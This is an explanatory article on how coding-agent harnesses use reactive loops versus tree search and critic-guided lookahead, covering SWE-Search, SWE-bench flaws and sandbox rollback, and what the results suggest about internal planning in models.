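# Explicit search and step-by-step loops in software agents, and what the comparison shows about internal planning

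## What separates a reactive agent from one that searches?

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program, called the harness, that lets it work on real software. The harness turns some of the model's text into commands, such as opening a file or running tests, then executes them and feeds the results back to the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and analyzes the source code of eleven such systems, including Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google.

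Most harnesses run a reactive loop. They prompt the model for one action, carry it out, give the model the result and prompt it again, without ever comparing two possible continuations. Other harnesses use explicit search. They prompt the same model for several actions, or several complete solutions, then score them and keep the best. Chess and Go programs work this way, and the approach looks promising for programming because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

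The amount that explicit search improves a coding agent's results may be evidence about whether the underlying model plans internally. If search adds little, the model may already look ahead without help, or there may be another explanation, such as a scoring method that fails to separate good candidates from bad ones. Whether the model plans internally also matters outside engineering, because some arguments about power-seeking AI apply only to systems that make and carry out plans based on a model of the world.

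### One bug, one action at a time

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a short bug report from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user passes the string "(2*x)/(x-1)" to a function named `kernS`, which should turn it into a mathematical expression. Python stops with an error because the function reads a variable, `kern`, that has no value yet. The report also includes the line that fails, `hit = kern in s`.

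In a hypothetical run, the harness sends the model the bug report, a list of tools and an instruction to reply with a brief thought and one action. The model writes that some path through `kernS` must leave `kern` without a value, and its action is to open the file. The harness opens it and adds the contents to the record. The model then writes that `kern` gets its value inside an `if` block but is read outside it, and outputs an edit that sets `hit` to False whenever the program skips the block. The harness makes the edit. The model's next two actions are to run the example from the report, which returns an expression, and to run the existing tests, which pass. It then marks the task as finished.

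*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this pattern its name, from "reasoning" and "acting". Formally, it adds the whole space of language, *L*, to the agent's set of possible actions, *A*. An action from *A* acts on the environment and returns an observation. An action from *L*, called a thought, only adds to the text that the model reads before its next move. It changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. A thought can still help by stating a plan, splitting a goal into parts or recording that something went wrong.

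"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested a reactive loop on PaLM-540B, a Google model, with no further training and only a few worked examples in the prompt. Its success rate was higher than that of agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In a hand-labelled sample of its failures on a question-answering test, 47% were reasoning errors, including runs where the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. A reactive loop has no other branch to return to when it gets stuck.

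A reactive agent takes very little code. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small teaching agent, Ark, whose complete loop is 18 lines of Python. The loop gets the next tool request from the model, stops if the request is "finish", and otherwise runs the tool and appends the output to memory. Under Ark's instructions, the model must choose exactly one action and then stop. With gpt-5.4-mini, Ark solved 8 of 10 small maintenance tasks, averaging about seven tool calls each.

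### The same bug, three continuations

An outer program can start that loop three times, each time from a clean copy of SymPy. Language models sample their output at random, so the runs can diverge.

One run initializes `kern` to an empty string. This prevents the crash, but Python counts the empty string as part of every string, so `hit` is true where it should be false. Another run catches the error and returns the user's text unchanged, which also prevents the crash but doesn't produce a mathematical expression. The third run finds the edit described above. The outer program passes all three patches to an evaluator, which may be a test run, a prompted model or a critic trained on past attempts, and submits the patch with the highest score.

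The result depends heavily on that evaluator. Running the example from the report exposes the patch that returns plain text. The empty-string patch may still pass if the wrong value of `hit` causes no visible problem on that one input, and then only a wider test or a careful reading of the code will lower its score. In one of Ark's two failures, the patch passed every test the agent could see but raised the wrong type of error when a customer record lacked an id, which the hidden tests caught. An outer program that ranked fifty such patches by the visible tests would not have rejected this one.

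Branching can also start in the middle of a run. Once the model has read the file, the outer program can request three candidate edits, score each before executing any of them, and carry out only the best. This is lookahead, which means judging an action by its expected later consequences before committing to it. By contrast, choosing among three finished patches only requires the ability to recognise a good result. Both procedures count as explicit search, and both can raise a score. More elaborate methods, such as the tree search that SWE-Search applied to coding agents, extend many partial runs and return to the promising ones.

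### The notation

Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, set out the vocabulary in a form that fits all of these programs. The environment (files, running processes, installed packages) has a true condition that the agent never sees in full. What the agent has is its history of observations *o* and actions *a*, and this history serves as its **state**:

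s_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

An **action** is whatever the agent issues at one step, such as a file edit or a test command. The history of a whole task, from the first observation to the last, is a **trajectory**. The **policy** π is the rule for picking actions, here the language model conditioned on everything so far:

a_t ~ π(a | s_t)

At step *t*, the agent samples its action according to the probabilities that π assigns to the possible actions, given the history. The reward is 0 at every step before the last, where it is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not.

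Q(s,a), the **value** of taking action *a* in state *s*, is the reward the agent can expect if it takes *a* and then follows π. Zainullina and colleagues also discount later rewards, but without discounting, Q(s,a) is the probability that the task ends in success after that action. The value of a state is the average of Q over the actions π might take. In the SymPy run, setting `hit` to False might have a value of 0.9 and catching the error a value of 0.1.

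Nobody hands the agent these numbers. One way to estimate them is by **rollouts**, continuations of the trajectory from that point: take the action, let the policy play on to the end several times and count the successes. A rollout can use the real environment or a model's prediction of it. Another way is to train a critic that predicts Q directly from old trajectories. With such a critic, one-step lookahead takes a single line. Sample *K* candidate actions from π and execute

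a* = the candidate a′ with the highest Q(s, a′)

The reactive loop is the case *K* = 1, where the score makes no difference.

There is a simple argument for expecting search to help. If a model makes each decision correctly 80% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes, the chance of *T* correct decisions in a row is 0.8 to the power *T*, or about 11% for ten decisions. Better choices at each step should therefore compound. But the argument weakens as a model gets better at noticing and undoing its own errors. An agent that reads its own test output has many chances to do this.

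### Three places where foresight can sit

The expression a_t ~ π(a | s_t) describes both a lookup table and a machine that examines a million possible futures before it outputs one action. The term "reactive" describes the outer program and does not specify what the model computes between receiving the history and answering.

An agent's outer program can do the planning ahead. The logs then show the candidates, their scores and the choice, and an engineer can switch off the whole procedure to see what changes.

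Search can also take place in **the model's written reasoning**. Before its single edit to SymPy, the model might write that an empty starting value would make the later check true for every input, and that setting `hit` to False avoids the problem. The harness receives one action, but the model has compared the likely results of two edits in writing and rejected one. This text may or may not influence the action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct succeeded on ALFWorld because the worked examples in the prompt closely resembled the task, not because thoughts were interleaved with actions. This shows that a model can write a plan that isn't the reason it performs well. The finding concerns prompting by example, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true of models that reason at length without examples.

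The last place is **the model's hidden states**, the numbers the network computes internally before producing each word. A model could represent the later test run in its hidden states and use that representation to select the right edit, with no visible deliberation. The trajectory would not show this, so researchers would have to read the hidden states, or alter them and watch what changes.

These possibilities can overlap. The critic that scores an unexecuted edit is usually a neural network, so how well a search program looks ahead depends partly on what that network computes internally. A search program may also use a model that has already weighed the same options in its text, in which case much of the search repeats that work.

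### How common the plain loop is

Valente writes that coding agents typically follow the ReAct pattern, and compares Ark with Codex CLI and OpenCode, a widely used open-source agent. In all three, the model selects one tool after another inside an ordinary `while` loop. Three agents are a small sample, but the entries for the two larger ones come from Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the source code of thirteen open-source agents. Seven of the thirteen use a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure. Two, Moatless Tools and DARS-Agent, use tree search. The other four follow a fixed pipeline, move through set phases or wait for a user to start each round.

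Commercial products follow the same pattern. All eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined run some variation of ReAct, usually with additions. The agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all have a mode that writes a plan before acting. OpenHands, an open-source system, can have a judging model review each finished run and either accept the result or send the agent back to work. Such a retry is not explicit search in the sense used here, because the program never compares candidates.

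Simplicity does not seem to hurt these agents' performance much. Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent, which is a loop and little else in roughly 100 lines, has reported scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size. The developers measured those scores themselves, on different models and at different dates, so the comparison shows that a plain loop can score well but is little evidence of what search would have added. A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only the program around it. Moatless Tools makes this easy because, as Rombaut describes it, a configuration setting determines whether the same inner agent runs under a plain loop or a search tree.

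### SWE-bench and its flaws

Much of the evidence on search in coding comes from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. The original, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023), collects real issues from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. The full set has 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, according to *MAGIS* (2024), a paper on an early multi-agent system. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the work.

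The agent receives the issue text and the code, and returns a patch. Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some failed on the original code and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. For the SymPy bug, the hidden test checks that `kernS` turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the matching expression. The **resolve rate** is the share of issues whose submitted patch passes all the hidden tests. A search program may produce twenty patches, but it is graded only on the one it submits.

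**Pass@k** counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct, as if a perfect judge had chosen among them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts. If each attempt at any task has an independent 30% chance of success, pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the agent always solves the same 30% of tasks and never the rest, pass@5 stays at 30%. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k is therefore the most that any evaluator could gain by choosing better among the same attempts.

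Later versions changed the selection of tasks. Lite is a subset of 300 bug fixes that are more self-contained, easier, and cheaper to run. Verified, which OpenAI released with the benchmark's creators in August 2024, has 500 tasks. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for it, and their screening removed 68.3%, mostly because the descriptions were vague or the tests could reject valid fixes. On its best harness, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of Verified. The change of tasks alone about doubled its score, so scores on different versions are not comparable.

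*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025), from the company Scale AI, is a harder benchmark, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Some would take a professional hours or days, and no model tested in the paper solved 45% of the tasks on the first attempt. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, according to Scale Labs. The public part has 731 tasks. Its languages include Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

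OpenAI abandoned the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark, and the review did not cover the benchmark's other 362 tasks. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description.

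The audit also found contamination. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. The SymPy bug is in Verified, so a current model may fix it partly from memory, without planning.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement and then withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on Pro's public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken; an agent-assisted review found 27.4% and a panel of engineers found 34.1%. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports a separate audit that found 15 to 24% of the full set unsolvable. Some of the flaws OpenAI found help the agent. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the public tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete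 fix.

Several of the early search results come from Lite, which neither of these audits covered. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined Lite and found the solution written out in the issue or its discussion for 18 of the 300 tasks. Discounting such leaks and the patches that passed only because of weak tests lowered one GPT-4 agent's resolve rate on Lite from 18% to 9.33%.

These defects affect a comparison between a plain loop and a search program less than they affect an absolute score, provided that both programs use the same model on the same tasks, because both then face the same bad tests. The defects can still distort the size of the gain from search. Extra attempts raise pass@k when one of them happens to guess an unstated function name or passes a weak test with a wrong solution. Search can't improve results on tasks that no valid solution can pass or that the model already remembers, so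 a small gain on a contaminated benchmark may reflect the tasks more than the agent.

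## How does tree search over code edits work, and what did it gain?

Tree search keeps the steps that several attempts share and branches only where the attempts differ. Each node of the tree is a state, which consists of the code and the agent's history at one point, and each edge is an action that leads to the next state. This saves a lot of work compared with an outer program that runs the agent three times from a clean copy, because all three runs would probably begin by reading the same files.

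The difficulty is deciding which branches of the tree to extend. With ten possible actions at every step, a full tree of ten steps has ten billion endpoints, and each step requires at least one call to a language model. A search program for coding can practically take perhaps a hundred steps in total.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree a little at a time and uses the results so far to decide where to grow it next. DeepMind's programs for Go and chess made the algorithm famous. The search repeats four steps until it reaches a set limit.

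In selection, the program starts at the root, which for the `kernS` bug is the untouched copy of SymPy, and follows the branches down to a node worth extending. In expansion, the model proposes one or more actions from that node, and the program adds the resulting states as children. In evaluation, each new state gets a score, classically from a rollout, though a trained critic or a prompted model can also supply it. In backup, the program passes the score up the path to the root, so that each node holds the average of the scores found below it. If catching the error in `kernS` leads to three failed patches, the node for that decision gets a low average, and the program explores other branches more.

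Selection has to weigh a branch that has done well against a branch that the program has barely tried. The usual rule, called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), gives each child state *s* with parent *p* this score:

UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the average result below *s*, N is the number of visits, and *w* is a constant that sets how strongly the program favours less-visited branches. The second term shrinks as a child gets more visits. After a new result *r*, backup replaces the old average with (V_old × (N − 1) + r) / N, where N includes the new visit. A branch that averaged 0.5 over two visits and then succeeds on the third rises to (0.5 × 2 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

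*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) applies this algorithm to a ReAct agent. One model proposes actions, scores the resulting states and writes a critique of each failed attempt, which is added to the prompt for later attempts. Returning to an earlier state is easy in these tasks because the program only has to give the model the earlier text. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5 answered 32% correctly with plain ReAct and 63% with a tree search of 50 trajectories. Extra attempts alone helped much less, with the best of 250 ReAct runs reaching only 42%. But the agent received feedback on whether each answer was right, which a coding agent does not get from hidden tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the search used model-written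 tests and still raised GPT-3.5 from 56.9% with ReAct to 83.8%. GPT-4 reached 92.7% with the search, though Reflexion, a simpler method that retries after a written critique without building a tree, had already reached 91.0%.

### From short functions to whole repositories

A HumanEval solution is a single function, so a program can treat a complete solution as one action, but fixing a bug in SymPy takes many actions in a large codebase. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) applied Monte Carlo tree search to this kind of task, building on Moatless Tools. Its agent can search the code, plan, edit, run the repository's existing tests and write new ones, but it has no access to the hidden tests.

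To branch from an earlier point, the program must restore that point exactly. SWE-Search does this with git, the version-control system that most software projects use. It saves each code change as a commit and links each state in the tree to one commit, so it can return to a state by checking out its commit. This suits SWE-bench, where the files contain nearly everything that matters. But a commit doesn't restore a running process or a changed database. Zainullina and colleagues study search in environments that a program cannot restore.

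The same language model serves as both the Action Agent, which chooses the next action, and the Value Agent, which evaluates the result. The Value Agent receives the whole trajectory up to the latest action, including any test results, and returns a written explanation and a score from −100 to 100, which the search uses instead of a rollout.

The Value Agent gives its score after the program has carried out the action, so the score can reflect what an edit actually did, and the search can go back if the result is poor. This takes less foresight than predicting the effect in advance, but the Value Agent must still judge whether a half-finished repair is likely to lead to a correct one.

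The Value Agent often judged badly at first. In one example from Django, a Python web framework, the coding agent asked to see a method it needed for the fix. Under a general prompt, the Value Agent scored this request 0 because it proposed no code change. Antoniades and colleagues then wrote separate prompts for searching, planning and editing, and the same kind of request received 75. So the tree's scores depend partly on human-written instructions about what good progress looks like at each stage.

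### Feedback from a branch that failed

SWE-Search uses the Value Agent's explanation as well as its numerical score. When the program returns to a parent node to try a different action, it adds the explanation of what went wrong on the earlier branch to the model's prompt. The paper calls this hindsight feedback.

Antoniades and colleagues illustrate this with another SymPy issue, about `idiff`, a function for implicit differentiation. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, edited the code, ran the tests, which passed, and declared the task finished, but the patch was wrong. The Value Agent had no access to the hidden tests, but it noted that the agent's tests might have missed some cases and gave the state a low score. The program returned to the parent state and expanded it again with that comment in the prompt. This time the agent wrote more tests, which failed,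 and it kept editing until its patch resolved the issue.

A plain loop could in principle have done the same if the model had re-examined its own tests before stopping. Here the outer program added a second evaluation and a way to reopen a finished run. According to Antoniades and colleagues, many of the issues that only the search version solved followed this pattern.

The feedback also helped the agent vary its actions. Without it, the agent often took very similar actions each time the program expanded the same node, and choosing well among near-identical branches is little better than a single run. Part of this similarity may come from the default temperature for choosing actions, which controls how random the model's output is. It was set to 0.2, a low value that keeps a model close to its most likely answer.

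### How the program picks the next node

SWE-Search extends the standard selection rule with two terms for depth:

UCT(s,a) = V(s,a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)) + α e^(−β(d−1)) − γ √d

V(s,a) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in state *s*, based on the Value Agent's scores. In the next term, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s,a) is the number of times the program has taken that action there. As before, this term is larger for branches tried less often, and C sets its weight.

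The remaining terms depend on *d*, the node's depth in the tree. The bonus α e^(−β(d−1)) equals α at depth 1 and shrinks with each level at a rate set by β, which favors trying several first steps. The penalty γ √d grows with depth, but more and more slowly, from γ at depth 1 to 2γ at depth 4 and 4γ at depth 16. Antoniades and colleagues chose this shape to imitate an engineer who considers many approaches early and then settles on one.

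The program expands the node with the highest total and abandons branches that receive several low scores in a row. The selection step does not use a language model, unlike in some earlier search programs for web agents.

Suppose the program is working on the `kernS` bug and has two nodes to choose from. Node A is the edit that starts `kern` as an empty string. It lies at depth 6, has an average score of 70 and has had 4 visits, out of 5 to its parent. Node B is a different opening, in which the agent reads the existing tests for `kernS`. It lies at depth 2, has a score of 55 and has had 1 visit, out of 8 to its parent. With C = 20, α = 10, β = 0.5 and γ = 3, all invented for this example, the totals are:

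| Term | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 70.0 | 55.0 |
| Bonus for few visits | +12.7 | +28.8 |
| Bonus for shallow depth | +0.8 | +6.1 |
| Penalty for depth | −7.3 | −4.2 |
| Total | 76.2 | 85.7 |

The program extends B, although A's average is 15 points higher. If the new state below B scores only 25, backup lowers B's average to 40, and the second visit cuts the bonus it gets for having few visits to 21.0. B's total drops to 62.8, so the program returns to A.

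The constants strongly affect which node the search chooses. With C at 1.41 and everything else unchanged, A would have won the first comparison by 64.4 to 58.9. The paper's default settings list an exploration parameter of 1.41 and a factor of 200 for the shallow-depth bonus. If both enter the formula without rescaling, visit counts hardly affect the choice, because the values run from −100 to 100. A node at depth 1 would gain 200 points, enough to beat a deep node with a perfect score unless its own score was close to the minimum. The program would then do most of its branching near the root until it reached the limit on children per node. Such a search resembles several separate attempts more than a chess program's deep analysis of one position.

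### Choosing what to submit

When a search ends with several finished patches, SWE-Search passes up to five of them to a debate instead of submitting the one whose trajectory has the highest average value. Several copies of the model read the issue and the patches, and each writes an argument for one patch. Another copy then judges the debate and picks the winner.

In *Inference-Time Scaling of Software Agents Via Search*, a talk on the same system, Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2025) explain why they did not use a majority vote. Voting works when the correct answer is more likely than a wrong one. On these tasks the correct answer is often much less likely, so a vote would tend to select the agent's most common mistake.

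Debate can also favor a patch for reasons that don't affect whether the hidden tests pass. In the talk's example, the issue is that two scikit-learn methods, `fit_predict` and `predict`, give different results. Three of the candidate patches make similar changes to the tests. The copies of the model agree on patch 15 because its comments explain the change most clearly, which would be a reasonable preference for a maintainer.

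Still, the debate chose a correct patch more often than the average value did. Antoniades and colleagues found that, on issues with at least one correct candidate, the value function ranked a correct patch first 73% of the time, averaged over five models, and the debate chose one 84% of the time.

### Results on 300 issues

The experiments used all 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite and five models from 2024. The baseline, Moatless-Adapted, was a plain loop on the same framework. The search version could run up to 100 iterations and expand any node up to three times. The table gives resolve rates in percent. The last two columns show the relative gain, first as the increase divided by the baseline rate and then as the paper prints it.

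| Model | Plain loop | Tree search | Gain in points | Gain over baseline | Gain as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 31.0 | 5.3 | 21% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0 | 17.0 | 4.0 | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0 | 24.7 | 6.7 | 37% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 4.7 | 29% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6 | 17.7 | 4.1 | 30% | 23% |
| Mean | 17.3 | 22.3 | 5.0 | 30% | 23% |

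The paper's headline 23% relative improvement appears to come from dividing the gains by the scores after search instead of the baseline scores. GPT-4o, for example, rose 5.3 points, from 25.7 to 31.0. That is a 21% improvement over the baseline, but the paper prints 17%, which is 5.3 divided by 31.0. The other four rows fit the same pattern. Dividing by the baseline gives a mean improvement of about 30%, so the headline figure is too low. The absolute gain of 5 points, or about 15 more issues out of 300, gives a better sense of the result's size, because a relative gain looks large when the baseline is low.

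Llama's score is also uncertain. The main results list 17.7% with search, but another table in the same paper lists 21.0%. The printed improvement of 23% fits 17.7%. If 21.0% were correct, Llama would have gained 7.4 points, or 54% over its baseline, by far the largest relative gain of the five models. DeepSeek also scored 21.0%, so Llama's 21.0% may be a copying mistake, and 17.7% is the safer number.

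Chance could explain a good part of any single model's gain. On 300 issues, a resolve rate near 25% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the two GPT-4o runs were independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.7 points, so a gain of 5.3 points would not be conclusive. The comparison should be more precise than that because both programs faced the same issues, but calculating how much more would require the issue-by-issue results. The similar gains across all five models are better evidence that the improvement is real.

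The baseline was fair in at least one respect, since it was slightly stronger than the original Moatless agent. The original agent had to follow fixed sequences, such as planning and then editing. Antoniades and colleagues let the agent move from planning to any other kind of action in both the baseline and the search version. With GPT-4o, the original agent scored 24.3% and the adapted baseline scored 25.7%. The extra freedom also made endless loops more likely. The talk describes a base agent that kept running faulty tests that could not pass, while the search version detected the failures and expanded an earlier node with feedback. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing a weakness in these particular agents.

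These results come from early coding agents. The plain loop solved only a quarter of the tasks in Lite, which left many mistakes that an outer program could catch. The effect on a much stronger model could be quite different.

### How much of the gain came from the tree?

Compared with the baseline, SWE-Search added tree search, a second model role that criticised the work, a debate over the final answer and far more computation, so the five-point gain measures the combined effect of these changes.

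For some models, much of the gain seems to have come from the debate. With search, GPT-4o produced at least one correct patch among its final candidates for 34.0% of issues. A chart in the paper shows that the value function ranked the correct patch first in 77% of those cases. Submitting its choice would have resolved about 26% of all issues, hardly more than the plain loop's 25.7%. For Llama, the value function chose correctly only a third of the time, which implies a resolve rate of about 7%, well below the baseline. For DeepSeek, it chose correctly in 91% of cases and would have kept nearly the whole gain. These are rough estimates, since the chart's percentages don't match the resolve rates exactly, but they suggest that tree search with a poor final choice can be worse than no search.

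The larger gap in the evidence is that the search used more computation than the baseline. The baseline received one run per issue, while the search received up to 100 iterations, each of which can require one call to choose an action and another to score it. The debate added further computation. Antoniades and colleagues find that the number of solved issues keeps rising with more iterations for every model, but more attempts of any kind would probably solve more issues too.

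The paper doesn't report a control at equal compute, which would run the plain loop many times and let the same debate choose among the patches. It also gives no pass@5 for the baseline. GPT-4o's baseline resolve rate of 25.7% is compatible with a pass@5 anywhere from 25.7% to about 77%, depending on how often repeated runs solve the same issues. The search version's 34.0% is near the bottom of that range, so five plain runs might have done as well.

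### Too few different ideas

If the judge had always picked a correct candidate when one existed, GPT-4o's score with search would have risen by only 3 points and Qwen's by 1. Most of the remaining issues had no correct candidate, so a better judge would not have helped with them.

In the talk, Antoniades and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about why additional search eventually stops helping. They say the models can generate only a limited number of distinct solutions, even with feedback. They also report that the models had limited ability to plan the search and allocate resources themselves, and illustrate this by giving a model the tree as a text drawing. They propose training models to make better use of extra computation. The finding about limited planning concerns the models of the time, and it is evidence against the view that the gains were small because these agents already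 planned so well internally that an outer search had little to add.

Using a different model seems to have produced more variety than searching longer with the same one. Search raised GPT-4o's total by 16 issues, to 93. The other four models together solved 33 issues that GPT-4o with search did not. Combining the results would give 126, or 42% of the benchmark, but only with a judge that always recognised the correct patch.

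Two later systems keep the tree of code states but let new branches start from information the model would not have if the program simply asked it to try again. *SWE-Debate* (2025) holds a debate before the search begins to produce a plan that names the places to change. The steps of that plan become the tree's first branches. *SWE-Exp* (2025) stores lessons from earlier attempts at other issues and retrieves similar ones when the search reaches a decision. It also uses one model to set the direction of the next action and another to carry it out.

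## How can an agent look ahead when its environment cannot be rewound?

SWE-Search can return to an earlier state because it tracks only files, which git can restore. A coding agent usually works inside a container, an isolated environment that also holds running processes and their memory. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if a program cannot save its state at an arbitrary step and restore it later, and if each action changes that state in place. They classify the Docker containers that coding agents commonly use as non-serializable.

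Monte Carlo tree search cannot run in an environment that cannot be rewound, because it has to start several continuations from the same state. The state must match exactly, or the search would average results from different situations.

### Why a running container is hard to restore

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in Django. It starts a web server in the background, adds a row to a test database and then makes a bad edit. Checking out the earlier commit restores the source code, but the server may still have the bad version in memory, and a database outside the repository keeps the extra row. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring only the processes is just as harmful, because they then go on working with files that have since changed.

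*TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that Docker cannot clone a running container. A separate tool, CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), can write running processes to disk and rebuild them later. According to Zainullina and colleagues, CRIU cannot guarantee that shared memory and the channels between processes will be restored intact. Restored processes may also have trouble with their IDs or lose their link to the process that started them.

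The program could instead start a fresh container and replay every earlier action. This repeats slow steps such as compiling code and running tests, and the result can still differ if it depends on the current time, an external system or the order in which processes run. Dong and colleagues measured this method on tree searches over SWE-bench tasks. Each restoration took 14.2 seconds. Copying files took 4% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and repeating earlier actions took 51%. A search that went back a hundred times would spend about 24 minutes on restoration.

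Zainullina and colleagues accept that SWE-Search gained something by restoring only files. But they expect the approach to have problems with external systems that keep their own state, and with race conditions, bugs that depend on which of two processes acts first.

### Faster ways to rewind

Better software can remove part of this obstacle. Dong and colleagues found that one step of a tree search changed on average 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file system, so they built a sandbox that saves only the changes. It records files in layers and goes back by switching to an earlier set of layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the processes and makes a new copy from it whenever the search returns to that state. A rollback takes about 2 milliseconds. On SWE-bench tree searches, saving and restoring states took 1% to 2% of total time, compared with 39% to 51% in other sandboxes.

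Other work has the same aim. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes operating-system functions that give each branch its own files and processes, and reports a preliminary evaluation. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) uses CRIU to start several branches from one saved state for agents that operate graphical interfaces. It reports that its checks do not prove that the restored state is fully equivalent, and that later execution may differ when external services are involved. Some environments will remain impossible to rewind, because no sandbox can recall an email that an agent has sent.

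### Choosing an action before running it

Zainullina and colleagues use one-step lookahead, in which a trained critic scores *K* candidate actions before any of them runs, so the container never has to return to an earlier state.

For the `kernS` bug, the critic would have to choose among the three candidate edits based on their text and the history so far, without the test results that SWE-Search would have.

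The method adds little to the cost of running the policy. The model generates *K* times as much output, but most of an agent's cost comes from input, since the model reads a long history at every step. The program can also generate the candidates in parallel, although it must wait for the longest one and then for the critic's scores.

### How the critic learns from the final result

Zainullina and colleagues made the critic from Llama-3.1-70B by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. They trained it on 80,000 successful and failed trajectories for issues outside the SWE-bench test set. These trajectories came from successive versions of Qwen2.5-72B. In each round, the model tried the training issues, and the team then fine-tuned it on a selection of its successful runs. The final version is the "Qwen-based policy" in the results below.

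A trajectory may contain dozens of actions but has only one label, the final result. The simplest training method, Monte Carlo, gives every action that label, discounted by its distance from the end. This is noisy because if the agent opens the right file and later makes a bad edit, the critic learns to give opening the file a low score. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead uses the critic's own estimate for the next action as the target. This reduces the noise but passes on the critic's errors.

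TD(λ) mixes the two methods. Because the only reward comes at the end, the target G for the action at step *t* is

G_t = γ [(1 − λ) Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + λ G_{t+1}]

and the target for the last action is the final result. Here γ is the discount for later rewards, and λ sets the mixture. Setting λ to 1 gives Monte Carlo, and setting it to 0 gives pure one-step TD.

For example, an agent opens a file, edits it and submits, and the run fails. Before the update, the critic valued these actions at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.7, the target for submitting is 0. The target for the edit is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.24, and the target for opening the file is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.24, or about 0.35. Monte Carlo would set all three targets to 0. TD(λ) attributes more of the failure to the later actions and slightly raises the value of opening the file, because the critic had valued the edit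 that followed at 0.6.

A λ of 0.7 gave the highest success rate in the experiments, better than either extreme. In a separate test with Monte Carlo targets, less discounting also helped. The agent's trajectories became longer, and a manual review suggested that it was less likely to skip steps with no immediate reward, such as reproducing the bug or running tests.

### Where the foresight comes from

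The program doesn't run the rejected actions or predict what they would print, so any foresight must come from the critic, which has learned how similar situations ended. We can't tell from a low score alone whether the critic worked out what the tests would do after the empty-string edit or recognised a kind of edit that often fails.

The larger critic helped more. When each agent ran only once per issue, the 70B Llama critic raised the Qwen-based policy's success rate from 16.2% to 26.8%, while the 8B version raised it to 21.0%. Zainullina and colleagues see this as a hint that the critic performs a non-trivial computation, but a larger model could also do better by recognising more patterns. A critic based on Qwen2.5-72B reached only 22.8%, though its settings were tuned for Llama.

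The policy was fine-tuned to imitate only successful runs, while the critic was trained on tens of thousands of trajectories that included failures. Some of the gain may therefore come from the critic detecting actions that tend to go wrong, rather than from looking further ahead.

### Results on 50 issues

Zainullina and colleagues ran most of their tests on 50 issues drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified, using SWE-agent, an open-source harness. In the "until submitted" regime, the program restarts an agent up to ten times if it runs out of context before submitting a patch. These restarts alone raised the Qwen-based policy's score from 16.2% to 22.8%, so its baseline in the table already includes some extra attempts. The restarts made no difference to plain GPT-4o's score.

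The lookahead used four candidates per step. The table also includes trajectory selection, in which the agent completes *N* separate runs and the critic picks the one whose final action has the highest value. All figures are percentage resolve rates in the "until submitted" regime.

| Method | Qwen-based policy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| One-step lookahead | 32.4 | 29.2 |
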